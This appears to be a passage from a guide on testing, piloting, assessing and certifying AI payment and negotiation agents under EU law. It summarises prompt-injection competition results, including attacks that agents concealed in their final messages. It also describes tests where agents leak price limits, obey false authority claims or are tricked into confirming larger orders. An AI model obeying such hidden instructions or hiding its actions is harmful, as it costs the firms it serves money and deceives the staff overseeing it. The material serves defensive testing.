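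The solution is to test dangerous types of cases separately, in larger numbers than would occur naturally. If the agent handles 300 cases of changed bank details without an error, its error rate for that type is probably below 1%. At about 40 such invoices a month, the firm would then see at most one error every two and a half months on average. But adding more forged invoices to the February test would not have revealed the weakness behind the portal fraud, because none of the test cases included a false supplier record.

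Contract negotiation is harder to test because the firm negotiates only 200 contracts a year. Half a year without a bad clause would show only that the share of contracts containing one is probably below 3%, or six contracts a year. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from mock negotiations, and the checkpoint has to enforce the ban on certain clauses.

### When somebody is trying to make it fail

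The 3/n rule is no use against attackers, because they don't pick invoices at random. If one hidden instruction in 10,000 works, ordinary testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can put it in every invoice. The attacker may be able to practise on another copy of the agent, so the manufacturer might see only the attempt that succeeds.

Public competitions give some idea of what determined attackers can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents running on 22 models break rules in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. Instructions hidden in outside material, which an invoice agent constantly reads, succeeded 27.1% of the time,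 compared with 5.7% for requests made directly in the chat.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that used only hidden instructions. In 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final message also concealed it, so a clerk who read only that message would have had no reason to object.

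Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues don't regard the figures as real-world attack frequencies. But successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The organiser, Gray Swan, repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

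Newer models vary widely in how well they resist prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt against Opus 5, they succeeded 0.2% of the time. Differences this large are a good reason to ask the software company which model its agent uses.

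An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%. They aren't a random sample, and a better attacker may get a different result. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), further training raised an automated attacker's success rate within ten attempts against GPT-5.6 Terra from 6.1% to 45.0%.

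The manufacturer should therefore assume that an attack on the model will eventually work, and test what happens next. The tester replaces the model with a simple script that proposes forbidden payments, as an agent under an attacker's control might. The script tries payments to unapproved accounts, payments split to stay under a limit, amounts one cent above each limit and 1,000 payments in a minute, and the checkpoint has to stop them all. This test is more informative than trying another thousand hidden instructions on the model, because it doesn't depend on the tester's skill at fooling a language model.

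### Other agents

Unlike a hidden instruction in an invoice, a supplier's agent can put pressure on the manufacturer's agent over several messages. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) set three models against each other as attackers and defenders in 945 contests. The attackers won 11.4% of them overall, but the rate varied widely. The table shows how often each defender failed in a larger repeat of two scenarios.

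| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a secret | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Resisting a false claim of authority | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate of the three models over all 945 contests, at 7.9%, but it was the worst at protecting a secret. A firm that chose its negotiating agent by overall failure rate could pick the model most likely to reveal the firm's price limit. All three models are now several versions old, but the advice to test each weakness separately still applies.

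The tester runs 200 mock negotiations against agents built on several models. Some of these agents ask for the price limit, and others claim that the purchasing manager has already approved a higher price. In another 20 negotiations, an experienced buyer plays a difficult supplier.

A firm's own agents can also interfere with each other. *From Tasks to Teams* describes a method for testing teams of financial agents for outdated information, timing conflicts and fragile connections to other systems, none of which appear in accuracy scores. For example, two copies of the payment agent might read the same order balance at the same moment and both propose to pay it. Each proposal would be correct by itself. The tester sends the same invoice to both copies at once to see whether the checkpoint blocks the second payment.

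### Shadow mode

Prepared cases cover only situations the testers thought of, and some models detect that they are being tested and may behave differently. In the next stage, the agent therefore works on live invoices for a month, but it cannot pay anyone or send email. Staff process the same 4,000 invoices, at a cost of about €8,000, without seeing the agent's proposals.

Suppose the agent and the staff disagree on 60 invoices. The tester reviews all 60 without knowing who gave which answer, because reviewers who know tend to side with their colleagues. If the agent was wrong on 25 and the staff on the other 35, the firm also learns something about its staff's error rate. The comparison misses any invoice that both got wrong. In the portal fraud, the agent and the staff would have agreed on all three payments, so the tester also phones a random sample of suppliers to confirm their account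 numbers.

Shadow mode is less useful for negotiations. The agent can draft a reply to each of a supplier's messages while the purchasing manager sends her own, but nobody finds out how the supplier would have answered the agent.

### The capped pilot

Some faults appear only when real money moves. The bank may reject a format that the dummy bank accepted, or a supplier may respond to a partial payment with a new kind of reminder. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout, starting with experienced users, fewer tools or lower-risk systems. The manufacturer starts with 20 suppliers it has known for years and a cap of €25,000 a day, which equals ten average payments. A clerk checks each payment the same evening, so a complete failure would cost one day's cap, a quarter of what the board is prepared to lose.

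Eight weeks of the pilot produce 400 payments. If all are correct, the error rate is probably below 0.75%, which is weaker evidence than the isolated test gave. The pilot is meant to find surprises, so it should include two month-ends and at least one change to a supplier's bank details.

The finance director also uses the kill switch once without warning, while payments are waiting. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions procedures for suspending a system and reversing harmful actions among the things banks should consider. Staff practise reversal by deliberately sending a small payment twice to a cooperative supplier and recalling the duplicate.

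Regulators haven't settled how much freedom to give a pilot. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, has asked how its examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption from "appropriately controlled experimentation", according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. A pilot seems to need at least a written cap, an end date and a named person who can stop it.

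### Release, restriction or refusal

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to full use, but they warn that good scores alone are not enough. After each stage, the finance director decides whether the agent moves on, using rules she wrote at the start.

The person deciding whether the agent goes live releases it if each type of failure stays within its tolerable rate and no critical failure gets past all the controls. She restricts it if software outside the model can recognise the type of failure that occurred and send those cases to a person. She refuses it if a critical failure gets past all the controls, if nobody can explain a serious error, or if the software company won't say which model the agent runs on. She also refuses it if the tester didn't have enough time or access, however good the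 results look.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Two duplicate payments in 3,000 invoices, both involving credit notes | Restrict: a clerk handles all invoices with credit notes |
| Nine of 500 attacks lead the agent to propose a payment to a false account, and the checkpoint rejects all nine | No restriction, because the control worked |
| Two attacks lead the agent to email one supplier's prices to another | Restrict: the agent can no longer send attachments or write to more than one supplier in a thread |
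| The agent reveals its price limit in 40 of 200 mock negotiations | Refuse the negotiation job, and let the agent only draft messages |

With two errors in 3,000 invoices, the true error rate could be as high as 0.21%, or about eight bad payments a month, which is above the limit. The finance director can't just remove the credit notes from the results and call the rest clean, because almost any test looks clean without its failures. She needs to test the restriction on new invoices, which the shadow month supplies. If the agent makes no costly errors that month on the invoices it still handles, its error rate is probably below 0.1%.

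The signed release lists the versions of the model, instructions, tools and mandate that the firm tested, along with the restrictions and an expiry date. The firm keeps the test files with the release, including those from failed runs, because an outside assessor will want to see them. Clerks continue to check a sample of live payments. If the software company changes the language model, the firm returns the agent to the isolated test.

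## Carrying out an independent technical and legal assessment

The manufacturer planned and paid for every test behind its release decision. Before covering losses from the agent, the manufacturer's insurer wants an opinion from people who had no part in building, buying or testing it. EU law doesn't require such an opinion. The payment agent isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so it needs no conformity assessment. Even for most high-risk systems, the provider does that assessment itself.

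### Annex VI and Annex VII

Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out which procedure applies to each kind of system.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | Only under Annex VII |
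| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | Annex VII | Notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, such as employment and credit scoring | Annex VI | None |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |

The internal control procedure in Annex VI lets the provider assess its own AI system and doesn't require anyone outside the company to review the work before release. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its technical documentation to establish whether the AI system does too. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after release match that documentation.

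Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can look at the training and test data, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. After approval, it carries out periodic audits, which can include further tests of the system.

Suppose the software company adds a function that decides whether self-employed customers may pay late, based on their household finances. That is credit scoring, so the company would have to use Annex VI. It couldn't ask a notified body for an Annex VII certificate instead, because the Act offers that choice only for biometrics. According to the Act's preamble, this arrangement is suitable for an initial phase because professional certifiers have experience mainly with product safety and the risks here are different. The Commission can later extend Annex VII to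 the other areas without a new law.

The 2026 amendments didn't change this. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, replaces only Article 43's third paragraph, which covers regulated products. It also introduces codes for the types of system that each notified body may assess. For Annex III, those codes currently cover only biometrics, so no notified body could be designated to assess credit scoring, even if a bank wanted to use one.

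### From technical file to CE marking

Before selling the credit function, the software company would need five things.

| Item | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | A description of the system's purpose, versions, design, data, oversight, tests and known limits | Signed reports of tests on applicants the model had never seen |
| Quality management system | Written procedures for design, testing, data, suppliers and incidents | A rule on who approves a change of language model |
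| Declaration of conformity | A signed statement that the system meets the Act's requirements | A document that names the system and the signatory |
| CE marking | The mark that a provider puts on a product to show that it meets EU requirements | A digital mark in the software's interface |
| Registration | An entry in an EU database | The company and the system, entered before the first sale |

The company has to keep the file and the declaration for ten years. By signing the declaration, it takes responsibility for the system's compliance.

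After an Annex VI assessment, the CE marking means only that the provider has checked its own work, though buyers can easily misread it as official approval. Buyers can tell if a notified body took part because its identification number follows the mark.

The amendments reduce the paperwork for smaller companies. The Commission must create a simplified form for their technical files, and notified bodies must accept it. The quality management system should be proportionate to the company's size, but the level of protection must stay the same. The Commission must also publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

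A bank that builds a credit agent can meet most of the quality management duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law. A bank that uses such an agent must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights, but after the amendments it can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating that work.

### Where the harmonised standards stand

The standard on quality management, drafted as prEN 18286, is the first that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's timeline records two missed deadlines, in April and August 2025. That October the standards bodies adopted a shortcut. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes it as exceptional and temporary. If a draft gets a positive result in the enquiry, where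 national members comment and vote, the bodies can publish it without a final vote. They deal with the comments in the next version.

The standards bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is therefore presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the provider's compliance has to disprove it.

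EN 18286 covers how a company runs its development, not whether a particular agent works, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) seems to overstate the standard's effect when it claims that it "changes everything". A provider could follow the standard faithfully and still sell an agent that makes duplicate payments, though the provider should have a procedure for detecting them. The older international standard ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't replace EN 18286, because the European Commission considers the older standard's goals and definitions out of line with the Act's.

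Most of the standards that cover the system itself are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is a draft sent out for enquiry in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) is a cybersecurity draft from the summer. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists separate drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight.

| Subject | Standard | Status | What an assessor of agents lacks without it |
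|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal | – |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry began in May 2026 | An agreed way to decide which risks are acceptable |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, July 2026 | A benchmark for resistance to prompt injection |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development | A list of what the log must record |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development | A model for the instructions to deployers |
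| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development | A measure of whether reviewers catch errors |

The last column lists what an assessor would want from these standards, though the final texts may not provide all of it. Until they are published, a credit-scoring provider has to interpret the Act's general requirements and judge for itself whether it has met them. A provider of biometric systems must use a notified body when the standards are missing, but a credit-scoring provider does not have to, even though it has little guidance for assessing itself.

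How the standards are developed is also in dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November to make the process more transparent. Technical committees are in effect deciding how much human oversight a credit applicant can expect, so it matters whether outsiders can follow their work.

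### What the procedures miss

Jacobs and colleagues argue that an assessment of AI should cover the company behind the system as well as the system itself, and should continue while the system is in use. A single inspection isn't conclusive if the system keeps learning or if nobody can fully predict its behaviour. Much then depends on how the company deals with surprises, and assessors need to observe the company over time to see whether it follows its own procedures.

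Annex VII does well by this standard and Annex VI does badly, because under Annex VI the provider assesses its own quality management system once and no assessor comes back later. Suppose the credit provider's monitoring plan requires a monthly comparison of scores, and the comparisons stop in the fourth month when the employee who does them leaves. The file would still look complete, and customers would learn of the lapse only if an authority happened to inspect.

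Most of the article deals with regulated products. AI in a product's safety component is high-risk only if the law governing that product requires an outside assessment, and most of those laws were written without AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues find the most serious gap in custom-made medical devices, most of which need no outside assessment. The high-risk duties therefore don't apply to the AI in them, even when a software error could kill a patient.

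Some product laws also let an assessor examine the product without checking the company's quality management. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have added a quality management check, but Jacobs and colleagues noticed that it would also have dropped the rules on examining the technical file and testing the system. The adopted text on EUR-Lex requires both. Lawmakers have therefore answered this criticism for regulated products but left Annex VI unchanged.

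All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, though they write in their own name. It oversees private assessors and would probably gain work if more systems needed independent assessment. There is also a practical case for self-assessment, because notified bodies would have few finished standards to test a credit agent against, and waiting for those standards could keep good products off the market. Authorities can still inspect a provider later and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

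For agents, failing to follow up on an assessment seems a bigger weakness than not having an outsider carry it out. If the provider changes the language model in March, a thorough outside assessment from January is as out of date as a self-assessment from the same month.

### A proposal for payment and negotiation agents

The AI Act contains no procedure for assessing an agent outside its high-risk class, and the one described here is a proposal without legal force. An engineer and a lawyer work on the same record, because each needs facts that the other finds. For the manufacturer, the engineer might need eight days and the lawyer five. At €1,200 a day, the assessment would cost €15,600, or about six average invoices.

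Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private assessors who have contracts with the providers they assess. Assessors paid by the manufacturer are in the same position. A partial remedy is for the insurer to choose the assessors and the manufacturer to pay them a fixed fee in advance, whatever the result.

#### The technical part

The engineer first records what the opinion will cover: the job, the mandate, and the versions of the agent, language model, instructions, tools and runtime checkpoint. The finance director's release decision already lists most of this, but the engineer checks it against the live system. If the software company can't say which model version is running, she stops the assessment, because nobody could later tell whether the opinion still applied.

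She then compares the action inventory with what the agent's logins allow. The inventory lists only the actions staff know about, and the logins may allow more. The email login also lets the agent delete messages, which nobody had listed. A manipulated agent could use that to delete a supplier's warning before a clerk saw it, so IT withdraws the permission.

To save time, the assessor reruns only part of the set of 3,000 test invoices, taking every case that failed plus 300 drawn at random from the rest. If all 300 match the recorded results, then by the 3/n rule probably fewer than 1% of the recorded results are wrong. Because the agent's answers can vary, she runs each mismatch five more times before concluding that the record is wrong.

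Next she tries to breach the mandate. She first needs written permission from the manufacturer, the software company and the bank, because attacking a system without permission is a crime in most countries. The firm's own tester has already attacked the checkpoint directly, so she concentrates on ways around it. She tries an old bank login, asks an administrator to add a supplier without a colleague's confirmation, and submits payments in other currencies. Only the last of these works. The checkpoint lets through £9,900, which is worth more than €11,000, because it compares the number on the payment with 10,000 and ignores the currency.

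To verify the logs, she picks 60 of the pilot's 400 payments from the bank statement and looks for the matching log entries, to find any payments missing from the log. Then she picks 60 log entries and looks for the matching payments. She also tries to alter an entry using an administrator's login.

The finance director tried the kill switch once during the pilot. The engineer tries it again under worse conditions, in the evening, with the finance director away and the software company's servers disconnected. At its normal pace, the agent sends out about €1,000 for each minute the shutdown is delayed.

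The same steps work for a negotiating agent, with mock suppliers in place of invoices. The engineer tries to get the agent to accept unlimited liability, reveal its price limit or promise a larger order, then compares the agent's transcripts with the emails the mock suppliers received.

Each finding includes the evidence, the person who has to act and the deadline. Conditions should be specific enough for the engineer to check, such as "Two people must approve every new supplier, from Monday". If a condition only says "improve monitoring", nobody can tell when the manufacturer has met it. The manufacturer may correct factual errors in the draft but may not influence the results.

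#### The legal part

The lawyer has six questions, and can't answer any of them from documents alone.

| Question | What the lawyer reads | What the engineer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent bind the firm? | Signing rules, framework agreements, notices to suppliers | Every channel through which the agent can send a message |
| Does it handle personal data lawfully? | The data protection assessment and the data terms with the software company | Where invoices and logs go, and who can read them |
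| Do consumer rules apply? | The list of customers and suppliers | Whether the agent ever deals with private individuals |
| Do payment or financial rules apply? | The contract with the bank | Whose accounts the money passes through |
| Does the software contract give the firm enough control? | Terms on updates, logs, testing and help after an incident | Whether the software company can change the agent by itself |
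| Who bears the loss? | Liability caps and the insurance policy | The largest loss that the controls still allow |

The route a payment takes can affect who needs a licence. If the manufacturer pays suppliers from its own account, it is just paying its bills. If the money passes through the software company's account on its way to the suppliers, the software company may be providing a payment service without permission. Contracts don't always make the route clear, so the engineer follows one payment from start to finish.

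Consumer rules matter little to a manufacturer whose agent only buys from other companies. They would matter more if the agent also refunded customers of the manufacturer's web shop.

For the software contract, the lawyer can borrow from the amended Act, even though it doesn't cover this agent. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for it, specifying the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, except for makers of general-purpose AI models. The manufacturer should ask for similar terms, including access to logs and advance notice of updates.

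The lawyer also checks whether the software company's terms forbid turning the agent into a high-risk system. If the manufacturer later does so and becomes the provider, the software company must normally hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless its terms contain this prohibition.

Jacobs and colleagues warn that a CE marking doesn't protect a provider from claims over a defective product. The EU's new product liability rules cover software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals, not companies, so the manufacturer depends on its contract with the software company. If that contract limits the software company's liability to €40,000 and the agent can pay out €600,000 in a day, the manufacturer or its insurer could have to bear up to €560,000.

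### Can an agent that drifts pass an assessment?

An opinion on one version of an agent is of little use if the agent's behaviour gradually changes after deployment, for example because it stores notes on past cases or because another company updates the underlying model. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" can't currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. They say the difficulty lies in distinguishing adaptation that the provider anticipated from a substantial modification.

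The Act's rules support an argument for this conclusion:

1. A high-risk system must perform consistently, at an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, throughout its life.
2. A change that affects compliance requires a new assessment, unless the provider foresaw it in the first one.
3. If nobody can trace what has changed, nobody can tell whether the provider foresaw it.
4. The provider therefore can't show that the system in use still meets the requirements.

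A provider can monitor results without knowing what caused them, but this works for large changes and much less well for the unequal treatment that the Act is especially meant to prevent. Suppose a bank's credit agent decides 4,000 applications a month and approves 60%. If drift lowers that to 57%, the bank should notice within a month, because chance alone moves the monthly rate by only about 0.8 percentage points. But if the drift affects only a group with 100 applicants a month, chance moves that group's rate by about 5 points, which hides a 3-point drop. The bank would need nearly 11 months of data before the drop was twice the size of the random variation, and by then about 32 people would have missed out on a loan.

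Another reply is that software outside the model can limit what a drifting agent does. This is convincing for the manufacturer's payments, which all go through the checkpoint, but much less so for credit scoring. An unfairly low score is still a valid score, so a checkpoint would not normally block it.

The most effective reply is to make the drift traceable. A provider can do this by keeping the model version fixed, saving the agent's stored notes every night, and logging each change to its instructions and tools. The conclusion concerns only drift that nobody can trace, so it would no longer apply. This can be difficult if the agent runs on another company's model and that company changes it without notice. The written agreements that the amended Act requires should help if they cover such changes.

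Nannini and colleagues are probably right about high-risk agents without such records. Their objection is to poor record-keeping, though, and doesn't rule out agents that learn or change. To check whether an agent's changes can be traced, an assessor can choose a date a few months back and ask the provider to restore the agent as it was then. The assessor then runs 50 old cases on the restored and current versions. If the provider can't restore the old version, or can't explain why the results differ, the drift is untraceable for practical purposes.

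### The manufacturer's assessment record

The manufacturer asks for an opinion only on the payment job because the finance director has already refused to release the agent for negotiations. The assessors finish in April.

| Assessment record | 16 April 2027 |
|---|---|
| Covered | Paying approved suppliers and writing to them about invoices |
| Not covered | Negotiating contracts |
| Versions | Agent 5.0, checkpoint 2.4, mandate 7; the model and instructions named in the release decision |
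| Class under the AI Act | Not high-risk, as long as the agent doesn't evaluate people |
| Drift | The software company restored the agent from the first day of the pilot; 2 of 50 results differed, both because of a clerk's new prompt |

| Question | Technical evidence | Legal evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent stay within its payment limits? | The checkpoint blocked all 140 forbidden payments, after IT corrected the currency fault | The bank has agreed to enforce the daily limit | Pass |
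| Can staff stop payments in time? | The agent stopped within nine seconds and the queue emptied | The bank doesn't have to return a transfer it has already received | Conditional pass: hold each day's payments until the evening check |
| Can the agent commit the firm by email? | Hidden text led it to confirm a larger order in 3 of 50 attempts | Twelve framework agreements allow changes to orders by email | Fail: no emails to suppliers |

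The pass depends on both assessors. The lawyer concluded that the bank would probably bear any loss above the daily limit only after the engineer had shown that the bank's own system enforced that limit. After IT corrected the currency fault, the engineer repeated all 140 attempts because the correction had created a new version of the checkpoint.

The kill switch would have passed without conditions on technical evidence alone. In September the bank cancelled seven duplicate payments at the finance director's request, and everyone assumed it would do so again, but the lawyer found that it had not been obliged to. Under EU payment law, a customer generally can't withdraw an order once the bank has received it, unless the bank agrees. The kill switch therefore passes on condition that the firm holds payments until the evening, so that the switch can stop them before they reach the bank. The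 condition lapses if the bank agrees in writing to cancel transfers on request. IT builds the evening release into the payment service so that staff don't have to remember it.

It took both assessors to find the email problem. The engineer knew that hidden text could get the agent to write "yes, please send 40 drums instead of 20", but considered this only a nuisance because the agent had no authority to order anything. The lawyer knew about the clause on email changes but assumed only the purchasing department wrote such emails. Together, the two facts meant a dishonest supplier could obtain a binding order. The checkpoint would block payment for the extra drums, but the manufacturer would probably still owe the money.

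Good results in one part of the assessment don't make up for bad results in another, so the finance director releases the agent for payments with its outgoing email switched off. Clerks write the 15 or so messages a day that suppliers need. At three minutes each and €40 an hour, that costs about €600 a month. To restore outgoing email, the manufacturer can limit the agent to fixed templates or have the head of legal change the 12 agreements. In either case, the engineer repeats the 50 attempts, and the lawyer checks whether anything the agent can still send would count as an order.

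## What a certificate proves, and who may issue it

The April assessment cost the manufacturer €15,600 and covers one agent at one firm. The software company would rather show all its customers the same document, so in May it sends the manufacturer its certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. The salesperson suggests that further assessments are now unnecessary. Whether that is right depends on what the certificate covers and who issued it.

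### How to read a certificate

A certificate can cover an organisation, a product or a person. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, meaning its policies and procedures for developing or using AI. A product certificate covers a particular version of a product. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, a person's certificate shows that they are competent to do a job. A supplier that employs certified AI auditors may not be certified itself.

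A certificate that LL-C (2026), a certification body, issued to the Danish company Auditdata contains most of what a buyer should look for.

| Part | Entry | What it means for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The company's AI management system | An organisation, not a product |
| Standard and version | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | A later edition may ask for more |
| Scope | Use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes | Anything else is outside the certificate |
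| Exclusions | Statement of applicability, version 02, 12 March 2026 | The buyer has to ask for this document |
| Last audit on site | 2 April 2026 | Later changes are unexamined |
| Next audit | By 9 April 2027 | After that date, ask for the result |
| Expiry | 8 April 2029 | The end of a three-year cycle |

The scope is the part to read most closely. This certificate's scope refers to the company's own use of AI, so a customer interested in an AI function in one of its products should ask whether the certificate covers that function. The statement of applicability lists which of the standard's controls the company applies and which it omits, with reasons. The certificate also states that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products.

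Product certificates have different limits, which *SoK* (2026) describes for Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of IT products. A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in the configuration the laboratory examined, and doesn't mean the product has no vulnerabilities. The software company's certificate for the January 2026 version of the agent had the same limits, as the portal fraud showed.

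### What is on offer

Only some of the available schemes test an agent at all.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who does it | How often | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's procedures for AI | A certification body | Yearly, with renewal after three years | Whether any particular agent works |
| AIUC-1 | One agent and the controls around it | AIUC and an outside auditor | Tests every three months, audit every year | Whether the customer's own settings are safe |
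| STAR for AI | Answers to a questionnaire, plus an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the second level | The company itself, then a certification body | Yearly | How the agent behaves under attack |
| EU notified-body certificate | Quality management and technical file, among listed high-risk uses only for biometrics | A notified body | Periodic audits, renewal after at most four years | Anything about an invoice agent, which can't get one |
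| Assurance report under ISAE 3000 | Whether one system keeps to its mandate | An accounting or assurance firm | As the contract provides | Conduct outside the mandate or the period examined |

#### Management systems

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor first reviews a company's documents and then checks whether the company follows them in practice, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the certificate is evidence of a documented and audited process, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. Product names can obscure this limit. The title of Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* includes the agent platform Agentforce, although the standard concerns the management system behind the platform.

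The certificate can also serve as evidence of due care in a negligence suit. For the manufacturer, this has drawbacks as well as benefits, because the software company would use the certificate in its own defence.

Since July 2025, certification bodies have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It forbids them to advise the companies they certify on AI management, to carry out those companies' internal audits, or to outsource the certification work. Each auditor needs at least four years' experience in IT or data protection and one year related to AI. Lead auditors normally need experience from three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but during a transition period of about two years, three information-security audits count instead, so some lead auditors may be fairly new to AI. If a company declares its source code or raw data too sensitive to show, the certification body must decide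 whether it can still do an adequate audit.

#### Agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the manufacturer wants to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the scheme in 2025 with more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability. The scheme tests the agent in about 5,000 scenarios, such as attempts to extract confidential data. AI systems run and analyse the tests and people make the final check, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*. An outside auditor separately reviews the evidence, which includes production code, configuration and logs, according to the audit firm Sensiba. The certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent undergoes new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

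The buyer should ask how many attacks succeeded and how many involved payments. Five thousand scenarios spread over six areas could include very few false invoices.

AIUC links the certificate to liability insurance, with better terms for agents that do better in the audit, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compared this in Fortune (2025) to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags. In February, AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced the first policy for a maker of voice agents. Its example of an insured risk is an agent giving a customer incorrect information. The manufacturer would need to check whether such a policy also covers a payment to the wrong account.

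#### Questionnaires and assurance reports

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, launched STAR for AI in October 2025. At the first level, a company answers questions about its own controls and publishes the answers. The second level adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and software scores the answers. Both levels help buyers compare suppliers, but neither includes tests that try to make the agent fail.

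The manufacturer wants to know whether its agent keeps to the mandate, and an assurance report may be the best fit for that. ISAE 3000 is the international standard that accountants use for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests using it to examine whether an AI system conforms to its mandate, and treats this as separate from certifying a management system. The April assessment was similar in substance but was not carried out under ISAE 3000.

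#### How many certificates exist

Reliable counts of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are hard to find. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin, since accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. The largest public register, created by IAF, the association of accreditation bodies, held more than 2.55 million certificates from 2,335 certification bodies (IAF, 2025), but that total covers all management-system standards, most of them much older. The number of AIUC-1 certificates was probably small in May 2026, since companies were still announcing that they were the first in their category.

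The EU's notified bodies should be easier to count, because the AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list with each body's number and activities, as DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* shows. The list is probably still short, because a national authority must designate each body, and on 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had both of the authorities that the Act requires. Six had neither, according to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

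### Who checks the certifier

ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates, and in most countries nothing stops an unqualified firm from selling certificates. The main protection is accreditation, in which an accreditation body examines the certifier and keeps monitoring it. Jacobs and colleagues explain that each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which acts as a non-profit public authority. In the United States, ANAB does similar work. It publishes the names of applicants, including those for ISO/IEC 42001, and invites comments on them.

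ANAB accreditation confirms that a certifier meets criteria for competence, impartiality and consistent auditing, according to DQS, a certifier that ANAB has accredited. It doesn't mean that ANAB has checked every certificate an accredited certifier issues.

Buyers can look up many certificates in the IAF's register, but a missing entry doesn't prove that a certificate is forged. DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* states that the German accreditation body doesn't require certifiers to use the register. The IAF closed on 1 January 2026, and a notice on its *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021) refers readers to a successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. The safest check is to ask the certifier, using contact details from the accreditor's website rather than from the certificate.

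AIUC-1 has no outside accreditor. AIUC writes the requirements, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance, as Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out. The company seeking the certificate chooses the auditor and which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers were the firms they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents.

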